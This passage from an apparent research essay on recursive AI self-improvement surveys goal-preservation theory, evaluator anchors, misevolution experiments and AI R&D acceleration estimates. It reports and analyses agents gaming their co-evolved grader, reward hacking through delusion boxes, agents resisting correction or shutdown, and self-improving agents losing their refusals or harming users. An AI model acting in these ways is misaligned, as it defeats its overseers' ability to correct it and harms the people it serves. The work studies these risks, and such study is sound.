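The signs of this are stronger in the proofs. With the same amount of searching, the Red Queen Gödel Machine and the baseline tied at 3.73. The Red Queen Gödel Machine needed about four times as much searching to find its best agent, although the baseline had stopped improving by then. That agent scored higher than a well-known human-built system, which scored 4.07. But when the evolved grader is removed from the panel, the agent scores 4.03 and the human-built system 4.08.

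For each of the other systems, all three graders gave full marks to the same share of proofs. For the evolved agent, the two outside graders gave full marks to 40 and 45 per cent of proofs, while the grader that had evolved with it gave full marks to 60 per cent. The difference is only three or four problems out of 20, but it is what one would expect if the agent had learned to satisfy its own grader.

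Changing the tasks carries less of this risk than changing the judge. Another experiment used the robot task from Hyperagents, where agents write reward functions for walking but are tested on jumping. Adding progressively larger obstacles to the walking task raised the average test score from 0.306 to 0.365, and all five runs produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without obstacles. The researchers had written the obstacle tasks and their scoring in advance, so the agents had no evaluator to influence.

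### Whether an anchor makes a changing evaluator safe

Iacob and colleagues' answer to the danger of an evaluator drifting is the anchor, which no agent can change. They prove a limit on how much a replacement can hurt. Let $Q(e)$ be evaluator $e$'s true score on the anchor, and suppose that each estimate of it is off by at most $\eta$. Then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

The new evaluator's estimate may be too high by $\eta$ and the old one's too low by $\eta$, so replacing the old evaluator can lower the true score by at most $2\eta$. If the estimates are accurate to within 3 points, the drop is at most 6 points.

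This protects the evaluator's accuracy on the anchor, but the search depends on its accuracy on the work its own agents produce. The two differed widely in DeepSWE, where the anchor was a set of patches that had passed or failed the software tests. The reviewer's score on the anchor rose from 0.03 to 0.22 over the first three replacements, but the reviewers still accepted nearly every failing patch that the search produced. The last and best reviewer accepted 19 per cent of failing patches, where earlier reviewers had accepted 85 per cent of the same ones, but it also rejected more than half of the correct patches. It scored 0.64 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

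The anchor is also a fixed test, so it has a ceiling. If the system scores evaluators exactly on 100 labelled examples, each replacement must get at least one more right than the evaluator it replaces, so there can be at most 100 replacements. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a good anchor confines evaluators to its own standard, and that a weak or biased one lets them drift. The adversarial pool can push evaluators beyond that standard, but it changes from one epoch to the next, so the simple guarantee no longer covers the combined score.

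An anchor is therefore a worthwhile precaution, but it works best where it is least needed. In coding and computer-checked proofs, software can check the agents' work directly, so a learned reviewer is optional. For scientific papers, the anchor is a set of conference decisions. These record some reviewers' opinions, so an evaluator that matched them perfectly would also copy the reviewers' mistakes.

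For some questions, the loop has no ground truth to use when it chooses. It may take years to learn whether a new idea is important, and a test can't show that a program is safe in conditions nobody has thought to try. People can still read the work and judge it, but in this experiment they didn't, so it is unknown whether the writers that nearly doubled their acceptance rate wrote better papers.

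## Whether goals and safeguards survive rewriting

Rewriting an agent can change its goals as well as its performance. Theorists have argued that a capable enough system would protect its goals from such changes, but current agents show little sign of doing so. In experiments, their safeguards often weaken as a side effect of self-improvement.

### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he means tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. One of these is to preserve their goals. The argument, which he also gave in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), runs roughly as follows:

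1. The system chooses the actions that it expects to do most for its goal.
2. It can change its own code, and such a change affects everything it does afterwards.
3. Later versions will pursue whatever goal their code gives them.
4. A version with a different goal will usually do less for the present one.
5. The system judges the change by its present goal, so it will avoid changing that goal.

Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. A chance fault or an arsonist's suggestion might give it the goal of burning them. That change would be terrible by the agent's present standards, so it has good reason to examine every edit to its code before making it.

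The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that chooses actions for their effect on a goal, and says it doesn't matter how the system is built. But a language model may edit a file simply because the edit resembles good edits in its training data. If the model never compares the future with and without the edit, the argument doesn't apply to it.

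He also expects such systems to write their goals down as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. His reason is that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever. A theorem in economics shows that an agent can avoid this kind of loss only by acting as if it maximised some expected utility. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of the argument, points out its hidden assumption that an inconsistent system will rewrite itself to be consistent. This doesn't follow directly from the theorem, which shows only that such a system will lose out in certain circumstances. The system may never meet those circumstances, or the repair may use more resources than it saves.

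The fourth premise includes the word "usually" because Omohundro allows three exceptions. A strange utility function might base the system's reward on how that function is recorded in the system's own memory. A very large one might take up so much memory that the system would gain by deleting an unused part. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is deterrence. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals, even though taking revenge would set back its other goals. If others can see this desire, the agent may never have to act on it because nobody dares to harm it.

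### Judging the future by present or future goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

In their model, an agent can replace its utility function at any step. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function that it will have by then. A *realistic* agent scores every future step with the function it has now, while recognising that its later versions will act on whatever function they have. The two agents value an action $a$ at step $t$ as

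$$Q^{\text{he}}(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\right] \qquad Q^{\text{re}}(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\right]$$

where $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, $u$ gives a number between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The important difference is the subscript on $u$. The third kind, the *ignorant* agent, also uses its present function, but it predicts the future as if changing its code would have no effect on how it acts.

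Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent has ten games left and expects to win six, each win is worth 1, and there is no discounting. Suppose also that it would lose every game after the switch, because it would have no reason to play well.

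| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |

The hedonistic agent expects ten future successes because it uses a standard under which everything is a success. The realistic agent counts chess wins and expects none. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing as before, so it could switch by accident.

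Switching to the constant function always gives the hedonistic agent the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of the realistic agent acts as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. A successor that would act worse than the original after some observation has a strictly lower expected value than one that acts like the original, because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability. An agent that chooses optimally therefore won't pick that successor, and the same reasoning applies to each later choice. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as installing code that reaches the same decisions faster.

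The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent always chooses the best action by its own estimate.
- It knows how each self-modification will affect its later behaviour.
- It judges the future by its present utility function.
- The modification has no direct effect on utility or on the world, which respond only to what the agent then does.
- Nobody else edits the agent.

The fourth assumption excludes all of Omohundro's exceptions. Deterrence, for example, works only because other agents see the new utility function and react to it.

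The first assumption matters most over a long run. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose choices can fall short of the best one by a small amount $\epsilon$. In the worst case, its loss after $t$ steps of possible self-modification is

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

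With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the loss starts at 0.01 and reaches about 1.7 by step 50. By step 67 it reaches 10, everything the agent could have earned. The loss grows because discounting makes a change that will do great damage much later look almost harmless now, so the change falls within the permitted error.

Other flaws don't build up in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a utility function wrong by up to $\epsilon$ can lose at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.2 with the same numbers, however long it runs. It never makes a change that looks bad by its own utility function, so the error stays the same size. Tětek and colleagues stress that their results describe the worst case, in which an agent can change anything about itself at any time and no people can correct it.

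### Keeping the goal but faking the reward

An agent can keep its utility function intact and still alter the signals that the function takes as input. For example, a chess agent might leave its goal alone and reprogram the board to show wins. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't cover this case.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), examined this possibility with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before it receives them. A reward-seeking agent would set its reward to the maximum. It doesn't even need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it thinks that the box exists with probability $p$ and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without using it. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, so the agent will use it once

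$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure.

Two other agents also use the box. One has a goal defined by what it observes, so it produces the observations that count as success. The other gets utility from predicting its inputs correctly, so it feeds itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it can't learn about the world from inputs it wrote itself.

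None of these agents has changed its goal. The reward-seeker's utility function assigns high utility to a high reward signal, and the agent obtains one. This is the extreme case of reward hacking, and preserving the goal doesn't prevent it. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine wouldn't prevent it either. If using the box raises the reward, a proof of that would be valid.

Omohundro's remedy is to define utility by what happens in the world. A chess robot should value winning games, not increasing the number in the register that counts its wins. This is the right aim, but the robot still learns about its games through sensors, so its designers would have to define a win in a way that no false sensor reading could satisfy.

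Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can change. A reward-seeker with a delusion box already has the maximum reward, so the remaining danger is losing the code that keeps the box running. In a simplified case, they argue, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. It might therefore resist shutdown, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

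### Stable goals preserve mistakes

An agent that preserves its goal also preserves any mistakes in it. If the designers specify the utility function wrongly and later try to replace it, a realistic agent has the same reason to refuse as it had to reject the easy chess goal. Suppose that programmers tell a coding agent to maximise the number of tests that pass, then realise that they wanted software that works. The agent has reason to refuse the correction because, under the new goal, it would sometimes leave a faulty test failing, which is a loss by its present goal.

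Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent is not corrigible by default, meaning that it will not necessarily let people correct it. Designers cannot easily solve this problem by building an agent that learns its goals gradually. If learning changes the agent's utility function, the agent will count those changes as losses when it evaluates them with its current function, so it has reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any built-in habit of trying unfamiliar actions, because such experiments usually lower the utility it expects.

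Blocking a system's access to its own code may not be enough to prevent self-modification. Omohundro argues that a capable system would treat a barrier to self-modification as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it an aversion to editing itself, for example, it might build a second agent to run the improved code.

Some agents don't have this reason to resist. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, a summary of a 2021 paper by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, considers agents whose actions a person can override. Their response depends on the training objective, and some standard agents ignore the possibility of an override, which makes them corrigible. The ignorant agent in the chess example similarly doesn't take changes to itself into account, so it has no reason to prevent them. But for the same reason, it could damage itself without expecting any loss.

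The danger is greatest if people stop taking part in the process. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) discusses having AI do the research needed to align its successors with human interests. He argues that if people fully automate that work, building the first such system is the last alignment work they do, and nobody will correct it later if it is misaligned. He allows one possible exception, if the system could faithfully simulate people and consult the simulations, but this is not currently feasible.

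Conitzer doubts that people would get this last step right, partly because of safety failures in the past two years that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated. Even a good first system might not be enough. It would need a reliable way to pass on its goals, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving in general that a successor like itself is trustworthy.

### What happens to safeguards in current agents

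These theories describe agents that use a utility function to compare possible futures. A typical coding agent has no such function in its code, and its improvement loop mainly checks its score. A rewrite that makes the agent less likely to refuse a harmful request doesn't lower its score for fixing bugs, so the loop doesn't reject the change. I think this makes current systems most like the ignorant agent, which can damage itself without noticing.

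*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such damage occurs. It defines "misevolution" as self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended, and looks for it in changes to an agent's memory, base model, tools and workflow.

The clearest result came from a test that changed an agent's memory but not its model's weights. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised the strategies it learned. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

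| | Without learned strategies | With learned strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining 25 per cent of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced a successful attack. The harm therefore rose less than the fall in refusals suggests, but the increase was still large. It isn't clear how much of the effect came from the particular strategies, because a long prompt full of coding advice might itself make a model more likely to write code.

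An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue the wrong measure of success. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an agent that stores interactions that earned good feedback, then retrieves the most similar ones when it faces a new decision. A customer-service agent that does this may learn that refunds please people and start offering them to customers who haven't asked.

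Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases with such histories, in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the pattern that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent only reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories by hand to encourage this behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. They saw similar results when they simulated full conversations.

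Training the base model on its own output also weakened its safeguards. Shao and colleagues tested models that had learned by solving coding tasks they invented, and a model trained on planning tasks it had generated. All did worse on safety tests afterwards. In two 200-step runs with a safety test every ten steps, the decline was gradual, so there was no single bad update to remove. A separate agent that operated a computer lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

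When agents made and reused their own tools, the tools had potential vulnerabilities in over 76 per cent of cases. Agents also failed to identify and reject malicious external tools nearly 93 per cent of the time. The agents vetted tools badly, but these figures don't show whether an earlier version was safer.

Later work explains why such faults can last. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a September 2026 survey of these risks, notes that an agent may store a strategy that worked without the conditions that made it appropriate. If the agent then rewrites the strategy or builds other tools from it, people will find it hard to trace the fault and remove only the affected parts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends following each influence from one version to the next instead of testing an agent's parts separately. Outside attacks can also leave lasting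 faults. Roesner and Kohno found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) that flaws a self-modifying agent picks up from a corrupted benchmark often persist through later rounds on clean ones.

Telling an agent to preserve its safeguards doesn't reliably work. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes experiments in which the prompts required agents to stay within their authorisation, and nobody planted bad memories or asked for unsafe edits. Ordinary optimisation still produced failures, and the rule for selecting versions determined whether those failures persisted.

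Stricter selection blocks more harmful updates but also rejects more useful ones. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards halved the share of harmful updates that a system accepted, from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but raised the share of useful improvements that it missed from zero to 16.5 per cent. The harmful updates mostly damaged the agent's abilities, so the trade-off might differ for changes that weaken refusals. The failures also tended to occur in a few runs. The average can therefore improve while a few agents become much worse, and a developer who checks only the average would miss them.

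### When an agent can edit its own values

The studies of misevolution mostly examine safeguards that nobody told the agent to change. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) instead gave agents written values and, in one experiment, let the agents revise them.

The agents used Claude Opus 5 to improve programs for six tasks, including packing circles into a square, playing the game 2048 and matching product records. In each of 15 rounds, an agent read its instructions, chose one change, tested it and saved its work. The agents could change the program and build tools, but they couldn't change the scaffold that ran them, so this is a limited form of self-improvement.

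Liang and colleagues wrote four short sets of values based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The sets were openness (making bold changes), conservation (making small, well-tested changes), self-enhancement (beating existing records) and self-transcendence (putting the good of everyone affected first). One control group had no values, and the other had a text of similar length about irrelevant things like rain and birdsong. Each group had ten runs per task.

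Across all six tasks, openness scored higher on held-out data than having no values, and conservation scored lower. The measure of the difference is Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(\text{a run with the values scores higher}) - P(\text{a run without them scores higher})$$

The delta was +0.38 for openness and −0.27 for conservation. If there are no ties, a delta of +0.38 means that a run with the openness values scores higher than a run with no values about 69 per cent of the time. Self-transcendence also scored somewhat lower than having no values, and self-enhancement made no clear difference. The irrelevant text had no clear effect overall either, so the length of the instructions probably doesn't explain the results.

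The values also changed what the agents built. On a programming-contest problem that involves drawing a polygon around some points while avoiding others, all ten conservation runs kept the usual column-based search, while all ten openness runs replaced it with more flexible methods. Every openness run scored higher than every conservation run, but language-model reviewers rated the openness code as harder to maintain on average.

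Values seem to matter most when the task leaves many decisions open. In the game 2048, the groups' average scores were 1.81 standard deviations apart when agents could rewrite the whole program. The gap was 0.70 when Liang and colleagues kept the game-playing engine fixed and let agents adjust only its settings. The effect also depends on the base model. Openness kept its advantage over conservation with the cheaper Claude Sonnet but lost it with Claude Haiku, which hardly improved its programs under either set of values.

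Liang and colleagues then repeated the polygon task and let agents edit their values in every round. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups shrank to about a third of its earlier size.

| Values | Score with fixed values | Score with editable values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

On a preliminary reading, most of the revised values had become very specific to the task, and the statements tended to grow to several times their original length. The fall in openness is statistically fairly clear. The evidence for a rise in conservation is weaker, because the result only just passes the usual significance threshold and the researchers compared six groups.

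Omohundro's argument implies that the agents would leave these values alone if they were their real goals. The conservation statement even included the line "your objective is fixed, so deepen it and never redirect it". But this isn't a clean test of his argument, because every agent also had instructions to improve a fixed score. An agent might treat its values as advice on raising that score and rewrite them whenever the advice seemed unhelpful. The revisions didn't reliably raise scores, though, since the openness agents ended up with lower ones.

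People who write safety rules into an agent's instructions face a similar difficulty, because rules that an agent can edit may gradually turn into notes about its current task. Liang and colleagues avoided this in their main experiment by keeping a separate copy of the values and safety rules, which the system restored before every round. When agents were allowed to edit their values, the system still restored the safety rules.

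## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

A system can keep improving itself for years without speeding up if new ideas get harder to find as fast as it gets better at finding them. Experiments with single agents haven't settled which effect is stronger. AIDE²'s swap test was inconclusive, and AlphaEvolve cut the training time of its own base model by only 1 per cent. Most of the newer evidence comes from AI companies, which now use their models to do much of the work of building their successors.

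### A growth model

Economists use a simple equation for research that also suits AI. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, such as how much a model can do with a given amount of computing power, and let $R$ be the research effort that goes into improving it. Apart from a constant that sets the unit of time,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-b}\,R^{k}$$

The exponent $k$ is the return to effort. If $k$ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, some of the extra work duplicates the rest. The exponent $b$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With constant research effort, each doubling of $A$ takes $2^b$ times as long as the one before.

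Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software then means more research effort, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1+k-b}$$

Each doubling now takes $2^{b-k}$ times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if $k$ is larger than $b$, and longer if $k$ is smaller. The table shows both cases, with $k = 1$ and a first doubling of 12 months.

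| Doubling | Months if $b = 0.5$ | Months if $b = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 14.3 |
| Third | 6.0 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 24.0 |

Software becomes 32 times better in under three years in the first case and in just over seven in the second. If the first series continued forever, its total time would approach about 41 months, when the equation gives infinite quality, which no physical system can reach. Genewein and colleagues call such growth hyperbolic and note that frictions usually turn it into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity. Nobody knows at what point this slowdown would begin in AI research.

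Progress slows in the second case, but AI still speeds up research a great deal. With a fixed human staff and the same $b$, the second doubling would take 28.5 months and the third 68. A company in the second case would see this speedup and might easily conclude that an explosion had begun.

### Fast progress without compounding

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates speed from compounding with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. It applies to a whole development system, including its human researchers:

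$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing and integration into the next model, and $\sigma$ is how fast further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. In the simple growth model, where the full effect survives testing and integration, the number equals $k/b$.

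The general pace of research doesn't appear in the formula. Hiring more people or buying more computers can speed up progress without changing whether it compounds. A system can also pass the threshold while the acceleration is still too slight to notice. Burtsev therefore argues that a steep benchmark curve isn't enough to tell whether progress compounds, and that researchers need to measure the feedback and the growing difficulty over several cycles.

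Even above the threshold, delays limit the acceleration. If $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better research tool, a small extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however many experiments the company runs. Compounding can also end because, in Burtsev's illustrations, $\sigma$ rises as a research approach nears its limit, and the same feedback that was strong enough at the start becomes too weak to sustain it. A new approach could restart the compounding.

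Companies also learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and learning from the other's advances adds 0.4 to each. The combined number is 1.1, so progress compounds across the industry even though neither company could sustain it alone. Someone who measured only one company could miss this.

### Estimating the ratio

Past progress gives a rough estimate of $k/b$. In the model, when research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, software quality doubles $k/b$ times for each doubling of effort. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, and perhaps sixfold for modern models, which is equivalent to 1.6 to 2.6 doublings of software quality a year.

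Deciding what counts as effort is harder. If effort means the number of researchers, and that number doubled every year, the ratio would be 1.6 to 2.6, well above the threshold. But researchers also had more computing power for their experiments. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year and spending grows 2.5-fold, which together increase computing power 3.75-fold. If effort is measured by computing power instead, the same progress gives a ratio of only 0.8 to 1.4.

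Published estimates also fall on both sides of the threshold. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a best guess of 1.2 and treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. With $k$ at 1, their best guess would make each doubling about 11 per cent shorter than the last. If the first doubling took 12 months, the whole infinite series would take about nine years, which is slower than "explosion" usually implies. At 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the one before.

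### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI can supply more research labour, but researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for simplicity that the two matter about equally:

$$R = \sqrt{L \times C}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. If AI multiplies labour by ten and the computers stay the same, research effort rises only 3.2-fold.

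This changes the growth model because effort now grows only with the square root of labour, which grows with $A$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{b-k/2}$ times as long as the last. In the fast case, with $k = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, that factor is 1, so every doubling takes 12 months and the explosion becomes exponential growth.

One objection is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If that amount fell as fast as software improved, $C$ would in effect grow with $A$, and the fast case would return. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, so researchers must test ideas on models close in size to the next one. Those tests will still need a lot of compute if each generation of models is larger than the last.

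*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. In one version of the model, labour replaces computing power easily, which would allow an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. In another, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two are complements, so extra labour soon achieves little without more computing power. The data come from only four companies and from years when AI did little of the research, so they aren't enough to determine which version is right.

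#### Steps that AI can't yet do

Work that remains in human hands sets another limit. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs that run partly in parallel. If 80 per cent of the work runs 10 times faster, the whole runs 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80 per cent took no time, the whole would run only 5 times faster.

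The remaining fifth of the work takes up 71 per cent of the time after the speed-up, so it is the best target for further improvement. If AI could do half of it at the same tenfold speed, all the work together would run 5.3 times faster than without AI. That is a larger gain than making the other four-fifths instantaneous. Compounding therefore depends on AI taking over new kinds of work as well as getting faster at what it already does. The simple growth model leaves this out because it treats all research as one kind of work.

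Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that human review became a new bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the company's code. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it against past failures on its website and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible.

### Anthropic's figures about itself

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value.

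Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to work out what the increase implies for research. If the new code is as useful per line as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Other METR staff disagree, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the new code is as useful.

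A simple case from the discussion of Kwa's note shows why. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, and every project needs a fixed amount of each. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code means either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of the code is worth less than before. One commenter described the second at their workplace, where a team tests more product ideas than it used to but finds good ones about as often.

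Staff opinions point in the same direction as the code figures. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks the company to publish the exact question and say how long people spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

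#### From 3 to 52 times faster

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

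The test is useful for comparing models because the task stays the same, but the multiples are weak evidence about real training because, as Anthropic notes, they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. AlphaEvolve's much smaller effect on Gemini's training is a better guide to how much production code can still be sped up. The test also fixes the goal in advance, so it doesn't measure whether a model can decide what is worth speeding up.

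#### The result that didn't transfer

A more ambitious test gave agents an open problem in AI safety. A weak model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the researcher must use those labels to train a stronger model. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the method recovers:

$$\text{recovered gap} = \frac{\text{trained model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

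If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75 per cent has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent in five days. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

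The comparison wasn't quite even, because the people tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones and submit results for scoring as often as they liked. People had also given each agent a different direction to explore, which made the search much faster and kept the agents from all settling on the same few ideas. The agents also found shortcuts. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them ignore the weak model. Because of such shortcuts, Wen and colleagues used the mathematics and coding data only for later checks.

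The best method also worked on those two other data sets, but a second method failed on coding. The researchers then tried one of the agents' stronger ideas, which had recovered 78 per cent of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak, and they hadn't yet tried better ways of getting a stronger one.

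This failure matters for compounding because a discovery on models with half a billion and four billion parameters speeds up later research only if it improves the models that do the research. In Burtsev's terms, the agents produced a large gain, but $\chi$, the fraction of it that carried over to a production model, was close to zero in this attempt.

#### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic has also measured research judgement, which may be the hardest part of research to automate. It collected 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher was about to take an unproductive detour. It showed Claude the work up to each moment and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64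 per cent of the time in April 2026.

The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is some evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but it was measured at moments chosen because the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already good, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The judge was also a Claude model and may favour suggestions that resemble its own.

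Anthropic argues that its researchers could move much faster even if models never acquired good judgement, because most progress in AI comes from routine cycles of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. That seems right about speed, but Amdahl's law still limits the gain, because people can choose only a limited number of directions even if they spend all their time on it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

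The strongest outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the methods and figures. A small METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

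The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

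The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. The benchmarks are becoming less informative as models approach the top scores.

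METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace would be 1.2 without AI, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but it thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

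One such factor could be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration in three of four measures. A separate trend for reasoning models best explained this acceleration. That trend started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the trend for other models. A new kind of model can speed up progress once without making each later improvement faster.

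Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results from public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. METR also had results from Anthropic's unreleased models, and those results make that explanation harder to defend.

#### What the public can't check

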